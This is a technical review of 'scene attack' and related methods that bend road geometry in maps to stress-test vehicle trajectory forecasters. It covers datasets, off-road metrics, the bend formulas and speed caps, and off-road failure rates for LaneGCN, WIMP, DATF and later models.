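# Adversarial road-geometry and map attacks on vehicle trajectory forecasters

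## How forecasters use a map, and what counts as failure

A self-driving car uses a trajectory forecaster to help it plan a path around other moving vehicles. The forecaster is a model, today almost always a neural network, that predicts a vehicle's positions over the next few seconds from its recent motion, nearby vehicles and a map of the road. The car's planning software uses the predicted paths to rule out routes that risk a collision and to pick a safe one, as Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*. If the forecaster wrongly predicts that the car ahead will leave the road, the planner may treat the lane as free.

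Many attacks on forecasters manipulate other vehicles or the sensor data about them. A smaller line of research changes the road or the map instead. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021), Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues bent the roads in a standard dataset. Forecasters that almost never predicted off-road driving on the original roads often predicted it on the bent ones.

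### The forecasting task

Bahari and colleagues write the task as

z = g(h, S, a)

Here g is the forecaster and z is the path it predicts for one vehicle. The motion history h holds that vehicle's observed past positions, usually one to five seconds of them. S is the scene, meaning the map of the surrounding road, and a stands for the surrounding vehicles. In its simplest form S is a table of numbers, with one row for each lane point and two columns for the point's coordinates. To attack the road is to change S and watch what happens to z. (In practice h and a may have to change a little too, since a vehicle must still sit in its lane after someone has moved the lane.)

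The same past motion can lead to several futures. A car approaching a junction in a lane that allows both going straight and turning left may do either, and its past positions often do not indicate which. Forecasters therefore usually output several paths, called modes, often with a probability for each.

### Image maps and vector maps

The map is normally a high-definition (HD) map, which precisely records lanes, their connections and road edges. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy made its own. Cars with lidar, a laser scanner, drove each street at least twice where possible. Software merged the scans into a 3D model accurate to about 10 cm, and human annotators traced the lanes and other road elements on top. Because this process is expensive and roads change afterwards, there is interest in online map construction, which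 builds the local map on board from cameras or lidar as the car drives.

A forecaster can take in a map as geometry or as a picture seen from above, called an image map. *Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge* (2020) describes a typical method. The software draws the map layers first, each in its own colour, then adds vehicles and pedestrians to the same image, showing their motion history with older positions in paler shades. A convolutional neural network, a standard tool for image recognition, then passes small learned filters over the image.

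The forecaster in *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) takes a picture of 300 × 300 pixels at 0.2 m per pixel, covering 60 m × 60 m. It also receives the vehicle's current velocity, acceleration and rate of turn. For each of M modes, it outputs one probability and H future positions, each with two coordinates. The output therefore has (2H + 1)M numbers, or 183 for three modes of 30 positions.

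A vector map stores lanes as points and the links between them. Drawing a map as an image takes computation, as Fong and colleagues point out, and later layers can hide earlier ones. *VectorNet* (2020) instead represents both map elements and past motion as chains of short vectors. A graph network passes information among the vectors within each chain, then between chains. It outperformed its convolutional counterpart while using much less computation.

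*Learning Lane Graph Representations for Motion Forecasting* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents LaneGCN, the vector-map forecaster that Bahari and colleagues examined most closely. LaneGCN builds a graph whose nodes are short pieces of lane and whose links record which piece follows which and which pieces lie side by side. Graph convolutions repeatedly mix each node's features with those of its neighbours, and some connections skip ahead along the lane so that a node can also use features of the road far in front of it. The model then passes information from vehicles to lanes, between lanes, from lanes to vehicles, and between vehicles. The road's shape can influence the forecast through the lane-to-vehicle step.

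Many newer forecasters rely on attention, in which the network computes how much weight to give each element of the scene when processing another. For instance, *Fine-Grained Behavior and Lane Constraints Guided Trajectory Prediction Method* (2025) uses attention to add vehicle motion to the lane features, then feeds these lane features back into the vehicle features.

Neither the image-map network nor LaneGCN forces its output to stay on the road. Each takes the map as one of several inputs and outputs a list of unconstrained coordinates, which training has pushed towards the paths real drivers took. Both are also open to the same map alterations, which move lane points on a vector map and pixels on an image map.

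### The datasets

Four public datasets recur in this research. *Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) introduced the oldest collection of forecasting scenes with a vector map, and *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) introduced its successor. Both came from the self-driving company Argo AI, while nuScenes came from nuTonomy. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

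| Dataset | Cities | Motion history | Forecast | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | Pittsburgh, Miami | 2 s | 3 s | 324,557 scenes |
| Argoverse 2 | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington, D.C. | 5 s | 6 s | 250,000 scenes |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 2 s | 6 s | about 41,000 scenes |
| Waymo Open Motion | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Detroit, Seattle | 1 s | 8 s | 103,354 segments |

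The list of Waymo's cities comes from Waymo, and the company's *Motion Prediction* challenge sets the one-second history. For nuScenes, Wilson and colleagues give a scene length of eight seconds with six to forecast, which leaves two for the history. Argoverse 1 is old for this field, but new papers such as *Trajectory Mamba* (2025) still report results on it.

Most driving is easy to forecast, because most cars are parked or moving at nearly constant speed. Three of the four teams therefore searched their recordings for harder cases. Chang and colleagues searched 1,006 hours of driving and found 320 hours with vehicles at intersections, turning, changing lanes or in dense traffic. Such a search raises the share of unusual driving but cannot add road shapes that the cities lack, and Argoverse 1 covers only about 290 km of lanes. Its training and test scenes come from different parts of the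 same two cities, so a good test score is weak evidence about roads elsewhere.

### Displacement error and off-road rate

The usual scores measure distance from what the vehicle really did. Write zₜ for the predicted position at step t, yₜ for the true one, and T for the number of steps. Then

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖zₜ − yₜ‖ and FDE = ‖z_T − y_T‖

ADE is the average displacement error over the whole forecast, and FDE is the final displacement error, measured only at the last point. Both are in metres. When a forecast has several modes, minADE and minFDE score only the best one. The datasets compute minADE differently. Ettinger and colleagues take the lowest average error among the modes, while Chang and colleagues pick the mode with the best endpoint and report that mode's average error.

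Off-road scores use the drivable area, the region the map marks as road. Bahari and colleagues define two such scores. The hard off-road rate (HOR) is the share of scenes in which at least one predicted point falls outside the drivable area. The soft off-road rate (SOR) is the share of predicted points that fall outside it, averaged over scenes.

A forecast can have a low displacement error and still leave the road. Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s along the middle of a straight lane 3.8 m wide, which is about the average that Chang and colleagues report for Miami. The lane has a kerb on its right and no shoulder, so the drivable area ends 1.9 m to the right of the centreline. The car continues straight. A forecaster predicts six positions, one every half second, and gets the distance along the road exactly right, but its points drift to the right by 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8 m. The ADE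 is 6.8/6, or about 1.13 m, and the FDE is 2.8 m. Both are better than LaneGCN's averages on the original Argoverse 1 scenes, which are 1.35 m and 2.98 m. Yet the last two points lie beyond the kerb, so the scene counts in full towards HOR and contributes two points in six, or 33%, to SOR.

A second forecast stays on the centreline but overestimates the car's speed by 2 m/s. Its points run ahead of the car's true positions by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 m, which gives an ADE of 3.5 m and an FDE of 6 m. If one forecaster output both paths as modes, minADE and minFDE would both come from the path that ends up past the kerb.

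Real forecasters show the same split between accuracy and staying on the road. Chang and colleagues also measured drivable area compliance, the share of predicted paths that never leave the drivable area. Their simple recurrent network without a map had an ADE of 2.15 m and a compliance of 93%. A version that made its forecasts along lane centrelines raised compliance to 98%, but its ADE also rose, to 2.92 m.

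Displacement error is hard to interpret on an altered road because nobody has driven that road, so there is no true future to measure against. A tester could bend the recorded path along with the lanes, but a real driver might have slowed for the curve or taken a different line, so a gap of a metre or two from the bent path proves little. The off-road check needs only the predicted points and the new drivable area. If the road is drivable at the vehicle's speed, a competent driver would stay on it, so a forecast that leaves it is wrong whatever line the driver would have chosen.

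The check is still crude. Drivable areas in Argoverse can include the shoulder, and the predicted point is the centre of the vehicle, so a forecast can put two wheels over the kerb without penalty. Map errors have the opposite effect, because they can make a sound forecast count as off-road. On the original roads, only 1 to 2% of scenes had an off-road prediction, depending on the forecaster, and Bahari and colleagues attribute more than 90% of those cases to annotation noise in the drivable area. The result also depends on which mode is scored. They used the most probable mode for LaneGCN, but two other forecasters give no probabilities, so for those they used the mode nearest the true path, which favours those two. HOR counts only off-road predictions, which are hard to excuse, and misses forecasts that stay on the road but are still absurd, such as a sudden swerve into another lane.

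### Stress tests, map tampering and sensor deception

Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, consider it essential to specify an attack model, a precise definition of the attack that a forecaster should withstand. In work on roads and maps, "attack" refers to three activities with quite different attack models.

A stress test runs the forecaster on altered roads that a driver could still follow. Researchers and developers run these tests without meaning harm, and a regulator could too. Scene attack, the road-bending method of Bahari and colleagues, is a stress test despite its name. It is also a black-box attack, meaning the tester submits scenes and sees the outputs but not the inside of the network. The survey by Hagenus and colleagues separates adversarial robustness, which concerns small worst-case changes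 to the input, from natural robustness, which concerns changes that respect the physics of normal driving. Scene attack has elements of both, since it searches for the worst case among drivable roads.

Map tampering means changing the stored map data while the real road stays the same. The attacker needs write access somewhere between the map's maker and the car, which an insider at the mapping company or an intruder in its update system might have. To find the most damaging small change, the attacker may also need a copy of the forecaster. A white-box attack uses the model's gradients, the rates at which its output changes with each input number. Computing them requires the model or a close substitute.

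Sensor deception requires no access to the car's computers. If the car builds its map on board, a person at the roadside can try to alter what the cameras or lidar pick up so that the car builds a false map. The attacker must be physically present and probably needs some knowledge of the mapping software. Earlier sensor-level attacks used deceptive billboards, or patches and lines on the road surface. Bahari and colleagues note that these attacks did not change the shape of the road.

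How a good forecaster should use the map depends on which of these it faces. In a stress test, the altered map matches the imaginary road on which the vehicle is driving, so the forecaster should follow it. After map tampering or sensor deception, the map is false, and a forecaster that follows it may predict a path off the real road. Testers then have to count off-road points using the real drivable area, because a bad forecast could look fine against the false map's drivable area. A repair that makes forecasts depend more on the map could therefore improve stress-test results but leave the car more exposed to anyone who can falsify the map.

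## How scene attack bends a road

Bahari and colleagues needed many unfamiliar roads, each with a vehicle already driving on it, to test whether forecasters can follow them. Scene attack makes these roads by altering recorded scenes from Argoverse 1. It shifts the road ahead of one vehicle sideways, slows the vehicle if the new bend is too tight for its speed, and runs the forecaster. It then tries other bends and keeps the one that puts the largest share of predicted points off the road.

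### Moving the map points

The method first shifts and rotates the scene so that the vehicle sits at the origin and faces along the x-axis. Each lane point then has a distance ahead, s_x, and a sideways position, s_y. The point moves to

s̃ = (s_x, s_y + f(s_x − b))

where f sets the shape of the bend and b is the border where it starts, 5 m ahead of the vehicle in all the experiments. Since f is zero for negative inputs, the road behind the vehicle and the first 5 m in front of it stay exactly as they were. The method then undoes the initial rotation and shift.

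The same formula applies to everything else in the scene. The motion history lies behind the vehicle, so it keeps its shape. Vehicles beyond the border shift sideways with their lanes, as does the drivable area, which the method later uses to check the forecast. Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023) reused scene attack in *Stay on Track* to test a repair. They also shifted the vehicle's recorded future path, as a rough stand-in for the true path on the bent road.

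On an image map, the formula moves each pixel to a new position without changing its colour. The image shears column by column, so everything else it shows moves along with the lanes. At 0.2 m per pixel, a sideways shift of 11 m moves a column by 55 pixels. Bahari and colleagues describe this version in an appendix, without a separate experiment.

### Three kinds of bend

Write u = s_x − b for the distance past the border. For all three kinds of bend, f(u) is zero when u is negative. The smooth turn is a single curve followed by a straight:

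f(u) = α₂u^α₃ for 0 ≤ u ≤ α₁

f(u) = α₂α₁^α₃ + (u − α₁) · α₂α₃α₁^(α₃−1) for u > α₁

The curve lasts for α₁ metres, and α₂ and α₃ control how sharp it is. After the curve, the road continues at the slope it has reached. A negative α₂ bends the road the other way.

The double turn subtracts a delayed copy of a smooth turn from the original:

f_double(u) = f_smooth(u) − f_smooth(u − β₂)

The road bends one way, starts to bend back β₂ metres later, and ends up parallel to its old direction.

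The ripple road winds from side to side for as long as the map lasts:

f(u) = γ₁(1 − cos(2πγ₂u)) for u ≥ 0

It strays up to 2γ₁ metres from the original line and completes one wave every 1/γ₂ metres.

Bahari and colleagues illustrate the smooth turn with α = (10, 0.002, 3). Over the first 10 m past the border, the shift is 0.002u³. The bend starts gently, and at 10 m ahead of the vehicle (u = 5) the road has moved only 0.25 m. At the end of the curve, where u = 10, the shift is 0.002 × 10³ = 2 m and the slope is 3 × 0.002 × 10² = 0.6, a change of direction of about 31°. At 30 m ahead u is 25, so the road has run straight for another 15 m and the shift is

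2 + 15 × 0.6 = 11 m

How fast a car can take the bend depends on its tightest radius. The curvature of a line with slope f′ is

κ = |f″| / (1 + f′²)^(3/2)

and the radius R is 1/κ. Here f′ = 0.006u² and f″ = 0.012u. The curvature peaks slightly before the end of the curve, at u ≈ 8.6 m, where it is 0.0788 per metre. The tightest radius is therefore about 12.7 m, which is a sharp street corner.

The table adds the same figures for the paper's example of each other bend. The last column uses the speed formula explained further down.

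| Bend | Parameters | Shift 30 m ahead | Steepest slope | Tightest radius | Speed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth turn | α = (10, 0.002, 3) | 11.0 m | 0.60 | 12.7 m | 9.3 m/s |
| Double turn | β = (10, 0.002, 3, 10) | 6.0 m | 0.60 | 8.3 m | 7.6 m/s |
| Ripple road | γ = (6, 0.017) | 11.3 m | 0.64 | 14.6 m | 10.0 m/s |

Bahari and colleagues grade bends by transformation power, which is 3,000 × α₂ for a smooth turn, 3,000 times the matching parameter for a double turn, and γ₁ for a ripple road. All three examples have power 6, and the scale runs to 9. If the length and exponent stay the same, a smooth turn of power 9 reaches a slope of 0.9 and a shift of 16.5 m at 30 m ahead, with a tightest radius of 10.4 m. The double turn in the table is sharper than this even at power 6, so equal power does not mean equal sharpness across the three kinds.

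### Two side effects of the formula

Because the formula moves points only sideways, it narrows the lane. Take a straight lane 3.8 m wide. After the smooth turn its edges are still 3.8 m apart along the y-axis, but the lane now runs at an angle to that axis. Measured across its own direction, its width is

3.8 / √(1 + 0.6²) ≈ 3.26 m

which is about 14% less. (The lane also gets about 17% longer, so its area stays the same.) At a slope of 0.9 the loss would be 26%. A forecast that wanders 1.7 m from the centreline would stay inside the original lane and leave the bent one, which is slightly unfair to the forecaster. The effect is small next to a shift of 11 m. A method that moved points at right angles to the bent centreline would avoid it.

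The attack also changes the angles of junctions. A street that crosses the original road at right angles keeps its width and direction, because the attack moves the street's edges only along their own length. Beyond the curve, the street meets the bent road at 59° instead of 90°.

The other side effect is a jump in curvature where the turn ends. At u = 10 the smooth turn's second derivative drops from 0.12 to zero, so the road goes directly from a radius of 13.2 m to straight. To follow the centreline exactly, a driver would have to straighten the wheels instantly. The double turn ends the same way, from a radius of 8.3 m. The ripple road has its jump at the border, where a straight road becomes a curve of 14.6 m radius. A real driver would smooth out these jumps by straying slightly from the centreline. This is another reason to doubt displacement errors on bent roads, but it should rarely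 affect the off-road check.

### Capping the speed

A car that was doing 15 m/s on a straight road may be unable to take the new bend. Bahari and colleagues count a scenario as feasible if a human driver could pass through it safely, and they cap the speed at

v_max = √(μgR)

Here μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road, which they set to 0.7, g is 9.81 m/s², and R is the tightest radius anywhere on the bent road. For the smooth turn in the example,

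v_max = √(0.7 × 9.81 × 12.7) ≈ 9.3 m/s

or about 34 km/h. If the vehicle's history shows a higher speed, the method slows the history down. A car at 15 m/s covers 30 m in the two seconds of history. Scaled to the cap, it covers less than 19 m.

The cap is cautious in one respect, since it uses the tightest radius even if the vehicle would not get that far within the forecast. In another respect it is generous. It allows a sideways acceleration of 0.7 g, and road designers plan for much less. The Texas design manual, in TxDOT's *4.7 Horizontal Alignment*, relates speed to radius by

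e + f = V² / 15R

where e is the banking of the road, f the side friction factor, V the speed in miles per hour and R the radius in feet. On an unbanked road this is the scene attack cap with f = 0.7. Oklahoma's transport department uses far lower friction. In ODOT's *Superelevation Table (Low Speed Urban Streets)*, a curve with 4% banking and a radius of 42 ft (12.8 m) goes with a speed of 15 mph, or 6.7 m/s, which works out at f ≈ 0.32. At 20 mph the radius has to be 86 ft. Scene attack lets a car take nearly the same 12.7 m curve at 21 mph. So the cap is closer to the limit of grip on a dry road than to ordinary driving.

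This has only a limited effect on the test. If the forecaster ignores the smooth turn and predicts that the car will go straight, the forecast leaves the road about 15 m ahead, since there is 1.9 m of road on either side of the centreline. In three seconds a car covers 28 m at 9.3 m/s and 20 m at 6.7 m/s, so the forecast is off-road at either speed. A stricter cap would lower SOR, because fewer forecast points would lie beyond the kerb, but this scene would still count in full towards HOR.

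The slowed history is less realistic. If the driver held a steady 15 m/s in the recording, the altered history shows a steady 9.3 m/s. A real driver going 15 m/s would have braked before the bend, and the braking would have given the forecaster evidence of a change ahead.

### Scoring a bend and searching for the worst one

For each bent road, the method computes m, the share of predicted points outside the new drivable area, and the loss

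l = (1 − m)²

A forecast entirely on the road has a loss of 1, and one entirely off it would have a loss of 0. The car above is predicted to go straight at 9.3 m/s, with one point every half second, so the points lie 4.7, 9.3, 14.0, 18.7, 23.3 and 28.0 m ahead. The last three are off the road, so m = 0.5 and l = 0.25. Squaring doesn't change which bend is chosen, because the bend with the highest m always has the lowest loss.

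The search runs for 60 iterations per scene. Each iteration picks a bend, alters the map, adjusts the speeds, runs the forecaster and computes the loss. The bend with the lowest loss becomes the final scene. Bahari and colleagues' pseudocode lacks the line that updates the lowest loss so far, but their text makes the intention clear. If every forecast stays on the road, the loss never falls below its starting value of 1, and the attack fails on that scene.

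Because each bend has only a few parameters, Bahari and colleagues could use brute force, trying settings from a fixed list that they do not publish. They also tried methods that search a continuous range of parameters, but these did worse on LaneGCN, according to their supplement. Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next setting, sent forecasts off-road in 40% of scenes after 17.5 hours of GPU time. A genetic algorithm and a tree-structured estimator both reached 45%, in 25 and 12.1 hours respectively. Brute force reached 66% in 4.2 hours. Bahari and colleagues attribute the other methods' weaker results to their larger search space and the computing time they need. Scene attack's hard off-road rate therefore depends on the search used, and a longer list of bends could raise it but not lower it.

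Later users kept the name but changed the procedure. Hallgarten and colleagues applied each kind of bend to the left and to the right and reported the worse result. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) moved the test to Argoverse 2 and applied each kind of bend 18 times, at varying power, to 100 scenes. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) reports results on nuScenes and Argoverse 2 averaged over kinds and degrees of bend. Averaging gives much lower numbers than a search for the worst case. If one bend out of 20 sends the forecast off the road, a worst-case search counts the scene as a full failure, while an average counts it as a twentieth of one. Results from the two procedures are therefore not comparable, even for the same forecaster.

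### Can a vehicle follow the bent roads?

Leaving a bent road would hardly count as a forecasting error if a car couldn't drive that road, so Bahari and colleagues ran a rule-based model on the same scenes. It follows the middle of the lane, using a simplified model of a car's motion to plan a path the car could take. Its HOR and SOR were both 0%, to the nearest whole number, on every kind of bend.

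This is good evidence that the lanes still connect after bending and that a simple controller can stay on them. It is weaker evidence that a driver would be comfortable, or that the tyres would hold. The comparison with and without the speed cap gives some idea how weak. It covers only vehicles that were originally too fast for the bend:

| Model | With speed cap (SOR / HOR) | Without speed cap (SOR / HOR) |
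|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 33% / 85% | 47% / 92% |
| Lane follower | 0% / 1% | 0% / 3% |

The lane follower's HOR rises from 1% to 3%, which Bahari and colleagues cite as proof that the cap is necessary. But the lane follower still kept 97% of these vehicles on the road, even though all of them were above the speed at which a car would start to slide according to the friction formula. Either many were only just above the cap, or the lane-follower check is not very sensitive to grip. I would not rely on it to certify that a bend is safe at a given speed, because the friction formula does that better.

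Removing the cap adds 7 percentage points to LaneGCN's HOR, so excessive speed explains only a small part of its failures on fast vehicles. LaneGCN's rates in the table are higher than its rates across all traffic on bent roads, partly because a fast car gets further into the bend within three seconds.

Hallgarten and colleagues ran a similar independent check. They drew paths along the lane centrelines at a few fixed accelerations and measured the total probability of paths with at least one off-road point. It was at most 1.1% on any kind of bend. Paths drawn this way stay on the centreline at any speed, so the result confirms that the bent lanes still match the bent drivable area, but it doesn't test whether a vehicle would have enough grip to follow them.

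### Do such roads exist?

A road can be drivable even if no one has built one like it, so Bahari and colleagues searched for real counterparts in OpenStreetMap, a free world map maintained by volunteers. They took 20,000 random squares, 200 m on a side, from each of four locations (New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico). They used LaneGCN's map-reading component to turn each square into a list of 128 numbers, then grouped the squares into 1,000 clusters by these numbers to speed up the search. For each bent road, they retrieved the ten most similar real squares and ran the forecaster on them.

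It predicted off-road driving at real places in all four locations. The supplement shows nine examples, of which four are failures and five are successes. (The map links for both "New Mexico" examples, one a failure and one a success, lead to the same point at 19.39° N, 99.20° W, which is in Mexico City.)

The forecaster fails on at least some real roads, so the failures are not purely a product of the bending formula. But four failures in nine examples can't be used to estimate a failure rate in Paris or anywhere else, because the examples were selected from the results of a search for places that resemble scenes on which the forecaster had already failed. Estimating that rate would require picking roads at random, or in proportion to traffic, and counting the failures.

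Bahari and colleagues describe the real places as partially resembling the bent roads. They measure similarity with LaneGCN's own features instead of radius or angle, so two roads could count as similar even if one turns more sharply. OpenStreetMap has roads but no recorded traffic, so the vehicles in these tests and their motion histories cannot have come from the map. A car that really drove there might have slowed down or begun to turn earlier.

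### Generated maps and physics-based road edits

Scene attack can only bend roads already in a dataset. Bahari and colleagues acknowledge that their three kinds of bend cannot cover all real cases. They added lane merging, which produced an HOR of 14%, to show that other kinds can be added. A generative model trained on real maps could instead create whole road networks with new junctions and branches.

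They decided against generating maps with a model for two reasons. Generated maps can contain artefacts, and a model that imitates its training data tends not to go beyond it. Artefacts were a real problem at the time. *HDMapGen* (2021), which presents one such model, reports that lane lines in some samples are not smooth, although its examples are raw outputs and later processing might improve them. If a lane had a kink, nobody could tell whether the forecaster or the map was at fault for an off-road prediction.

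Map generators have since improved. *RoadWeaver* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first generates a rough layout, then a connected road network, and finally the lanes. It reports an error of 0.24 m where lane ends should meet, 94.4% lower than earlier methods, which implies that their error was roughly 4.3 m. Generating a complete map takes 1.39 to 3.50 seconds. The objection about artefacts is much weaker for a map like this.

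An invented map has no recorded traffic, so anyone testing a forecaster on one must also invent the motion history and the surrounding vehicles. Li and colleagues built RoadWeaver for driving simulators, which supply their own traffic. Scene attack keeps the recorded vehicles and changes them as little as possible, so if a forecaster fails, the bend is the most likely cause.

*TerrainForge* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a physics-based road editing method, also starts from recorded traffic, but it adds crests, dips and speed humps to 3D reconstructions of real drives or changes the friction of the surface. It calculates each vehicle's wheel torques from its recorded motion, holds them fixed, and recomputes how the vehicle would move on the new surface, using a vehicle model that includes suspension and tyre forces. It then re-renders the camera video from the new positions.

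Chen and colleagues compared their physics model with CarSim, a commercial vehicle simulator, on four slopes and vertical curves that they had not used to fit it. The typical error in speed was at most 0.007 m/s. The model also passed five of six harder tests on dips. In the sixth, both simulated cars slowed almost to a halt, then CarSim's rolled backwards while theirs stayed still.

They measure the effect on traffic, above all the gap between vehicles. In 18 recorded episodes, they added a crest 0.6 m high and compared two calculations, one in which every vehicle responded to it and one in which the car in front kept its original motion. At the worst moment, the two estimates of the gap differed by a median of 1.52 m for the crest and 1.41 m for a dip of the same size. Scene attack makes a related simplification. It moves and slows vehicles by formula, and no driver in the scene reacts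 to the bend or to anyone else.

TerrainForge does not test a trajectory forecaster, and its edits do not bend the road sideways. In the tests with several vehicles, each vehicle keeps its recorded path as seen from above. For a forecaster z = g(h, S, a) whose map S is a table of flat coordinates, a crest would change the vehicle motion in h and a but leave S unchanged, so it could not reveal whether the forecaster follows the shape of the road.

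The treatment of friction would carry over more easily. Scene attack assumes μ = 0.7 everywhere, while Chen and colleagues ran their braking tests at 0.4 and 0.8. Those values would cap speed on the example's smooth turn at 7.1 m/s and 10.0 m/s, respectively.

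## How often forecasters leave the bent road

Bahari and colleagues tested scene attack on three forecasters trained on Argoverse 1, which were among the best with public code at the time: LaneGCN, WIMP and DATF. WIMP uses attention to pick out relevant parts of the road and a graph to model how vehicles affect one another. DATF's training objective rewards forecasts for staying on the road. The table gives SOR and HOR for each forecaster.

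| Forecaster | Original roads | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple road | Worst of all bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0% / 1% | 8% / 40% | 19% / 60% | 21% / 62% | 23% / 66% |
| WIMP | 0% / 1% | 13% / 46% | 14% / 50% | 20% / 58% | 22% / 63% |
| DATF | 1% / 2% | 37% / 77% | 36% / 76% | 42% / 80% | 43% / 82% |

An HOR of 66% means that for 66% of the recorded scenes, the search found at least one bend that sent LaneGCN's forecast off the road. If any single bend were applied to every scene, the rate could be much lower.

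Dividing SOR by HOR gives the average share of a failed forecast that lies off the road. For LaneGCN this is 23/66, or about 35%, roughly the last second of a three-second forecast. For DATF it is about 52%. A typical failure therefore includes more than one off-road point.

LaneGCN's results on the two kinds of turn suggest that its predictions depend at least partly on the road's shape. A double turn begins exactly like a smooth turn, so a forecaster that always predicted straight driving would leave the road at about the same place on both. DATF and WIMP have similar HORs on the two, but LaneGCN's is 20 percentage points lower on smooth turns, possibly because it often follows the first curve of a double turn but not the second.

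### Gentle bends and parked cars

LaneGCN's HOR rises with transformation power, from 8% at power 1 to 35% at power 3, 49% at 5, 58% at 7 and 66% at 9. The low rate at power 1 is weak evidence that LaneGCN can follow gentle bends. If a smooth turn has the length and exponent of the paper's example, power 1 shifts the road by 1.8 m at a point 30 m ahead, so a forecast that ignored the bend would still end up inside a lane 3.8 m wide. At power 3 the shift is 5.5 m, and the same forecast would end up well outside its lane.

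Some scenes are nearly impossible to attack, for example because the vehicle is standing still. In an appendix, Bahari and colleagues exclude these scenes, and HOR rises to 81% for LaneGCN, 82% for WIMP and 99% for DATF. These figures need some caution. If the excluded scenes never fail, LaneGCN's rise from 66% to 81% implies that they were about 19% of the total, while its rise from 40% to 65% on smooth turns alone implies about 38%. Excluding the same scenes should give the same share, so either the exclusions varied or something else changed between the two tables.

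### Do the same bends defeat other forecasters?

The scenes found by a worst-case search might work only because of a quirk in one network. To check, Bahari and colleagues took the bent scenes that had sent one forecaster off the road and ran the other two on them without a new search. The table shows the resulting HOR.

| Scenes that defeated | LaneGCN | WIMP | DATF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 100% | 61% | 82% |
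| WIMP | 63% | 100% | 82% |
| DATF | 44% | 46% | 100% |

The failures mostly carry over from one forecaster to another. DATF leaves the road in 82% of the scenes chosen against either of the others, the same rate as when the search targets DATF itself. Scenes chosen against DATF are easier for the other two, perhaps because DATF also fails on bends that they can handle. Even in those scenes, LaneGCN fails 44% of the time, compared with 1% on the original roads. Quirks of a single network can't explain most of these failures, but all three networks could share a weakness because they learned from the same two cities.

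### Left turns, merges and collisions

Bahari and colleagues also varied the bends gradually on 100 random scenes and found more off-road forecasts on left turns than on right turns. They suggest dataset bias as a possible cause. The off-road check may also contribute. Cars in Pittsburgh and Miami drive on the right, so on a two-lane road the kerb is 1.9 m to the right of the car's centre, while the whole oncoming lane is to the left. A straight forecast therefore leaves the road sooner when the road bends left than when it bends right, because on a right bend it first crosses the oncoming lane, which still counts as drivable.

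On the example smooth turn, a straight forecast goes off the road about 15 m ahead when the road bends left and about 21 m ahead when it bends right. A forecaster that favors neither direction could therefore score worse on left turns.

The failure rate depends on the kind of road change. The lane-merge test mentioned earlier gave an HOR of 14%, so an unfamiliar layout alone is not enough to produce rates as high as those on bends.

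The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. When Bahari and colleagues counted predicted collisions with other vehicles instead of off-road points, the rate roughly tripled, from 0.55% on original roads to 1.68% on altered ones. A predicted path that leaves the road usually doesn't hit another vehicle within three seconds.

### Later forecasters

Hallgarten and colleagues repeated the attack on Argoverse 1 with their own trained copy of LaneGCN and a public reimplementation of another forecaster, MultiPath++. They measured off-road probability, the total probability of all modes with at least one off-road point. They also tested a rule that ignores the map and predicts straight-ahead paths at a few fixed accelerations.

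| Forecaster | Original roads | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 1.7% | 65.5% | 67.1% | 72.9% |
| LaneGCN | 0.7% | 38.2% | 63.9% | 61.2% |
| Straight-ahead rule | 14.5% | 58.2% | 57.6% | 61.9% |

LaneGCN's results are within four percentage points of the original results on every kind of bend, even though the measure is different. This is a good sign that the original results did not depend on one trained copy of the network.

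Both networks do far better than the straight-ahead rule on the original roads, but on bent roads MultiPath++ does worse than the rule every time, and LaneGCN is clearly better only on smooth turns. The rule has an unfair advantage because some of its paths include hard braking. A car that brakes from 9.3 m/s at 4 m/s² stops within 11 m, before a straight path would reach the kerb on the example turn. Even so, a network with a detailed map should do better than a rule that uses no map.

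Displacement errors also rose. Depending on the bend, LaneGCN's minADE increased from 0.65 m to 2.1–3.1 m, and MultiPath++'s from 0.77 m to 2.6–3.5 m. Hallgarten and colleagues measured these errors against the bent recorded paths, which only roughly approximate how a driver would take the bend, but the errors are too large for that approximation to explain entirely.

Abouelazm and colleagues tested a newer design, HPTR, on a newer dataset, Argoverse 2. HPTR is a transformer, a network built around attention. Its HOR rose from 1.5% on the original roads to 29.5% on smooth turns, 51.5% on double turns, 61.0% on ripple roads and 66.0% over all bends, with an overall SOR of 26.2%. The test used only 100 scenes, so sampling error alone could move the 66% by up to about 9 points either way, which is small next to the gap between 1.5% and 66%.

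*A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* reports a two- to sixfold rise in the off-road metric for two more attention-based forecasters, AutoBots and Wayformer.

In one apparent exception, *Path Diffuser* (Lee, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) applied scene attack's maps to diffusion models, which produce paths by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The tested models generate traffic for simulators from each vehicle's starting position, heading and speed, with no motion history. A plain diffusion model had an off-road rate of 5.1% on the original maps and 5.0% on the bent ones. In a second version with an improved network, the rate went from 5.7% to 5.5%.

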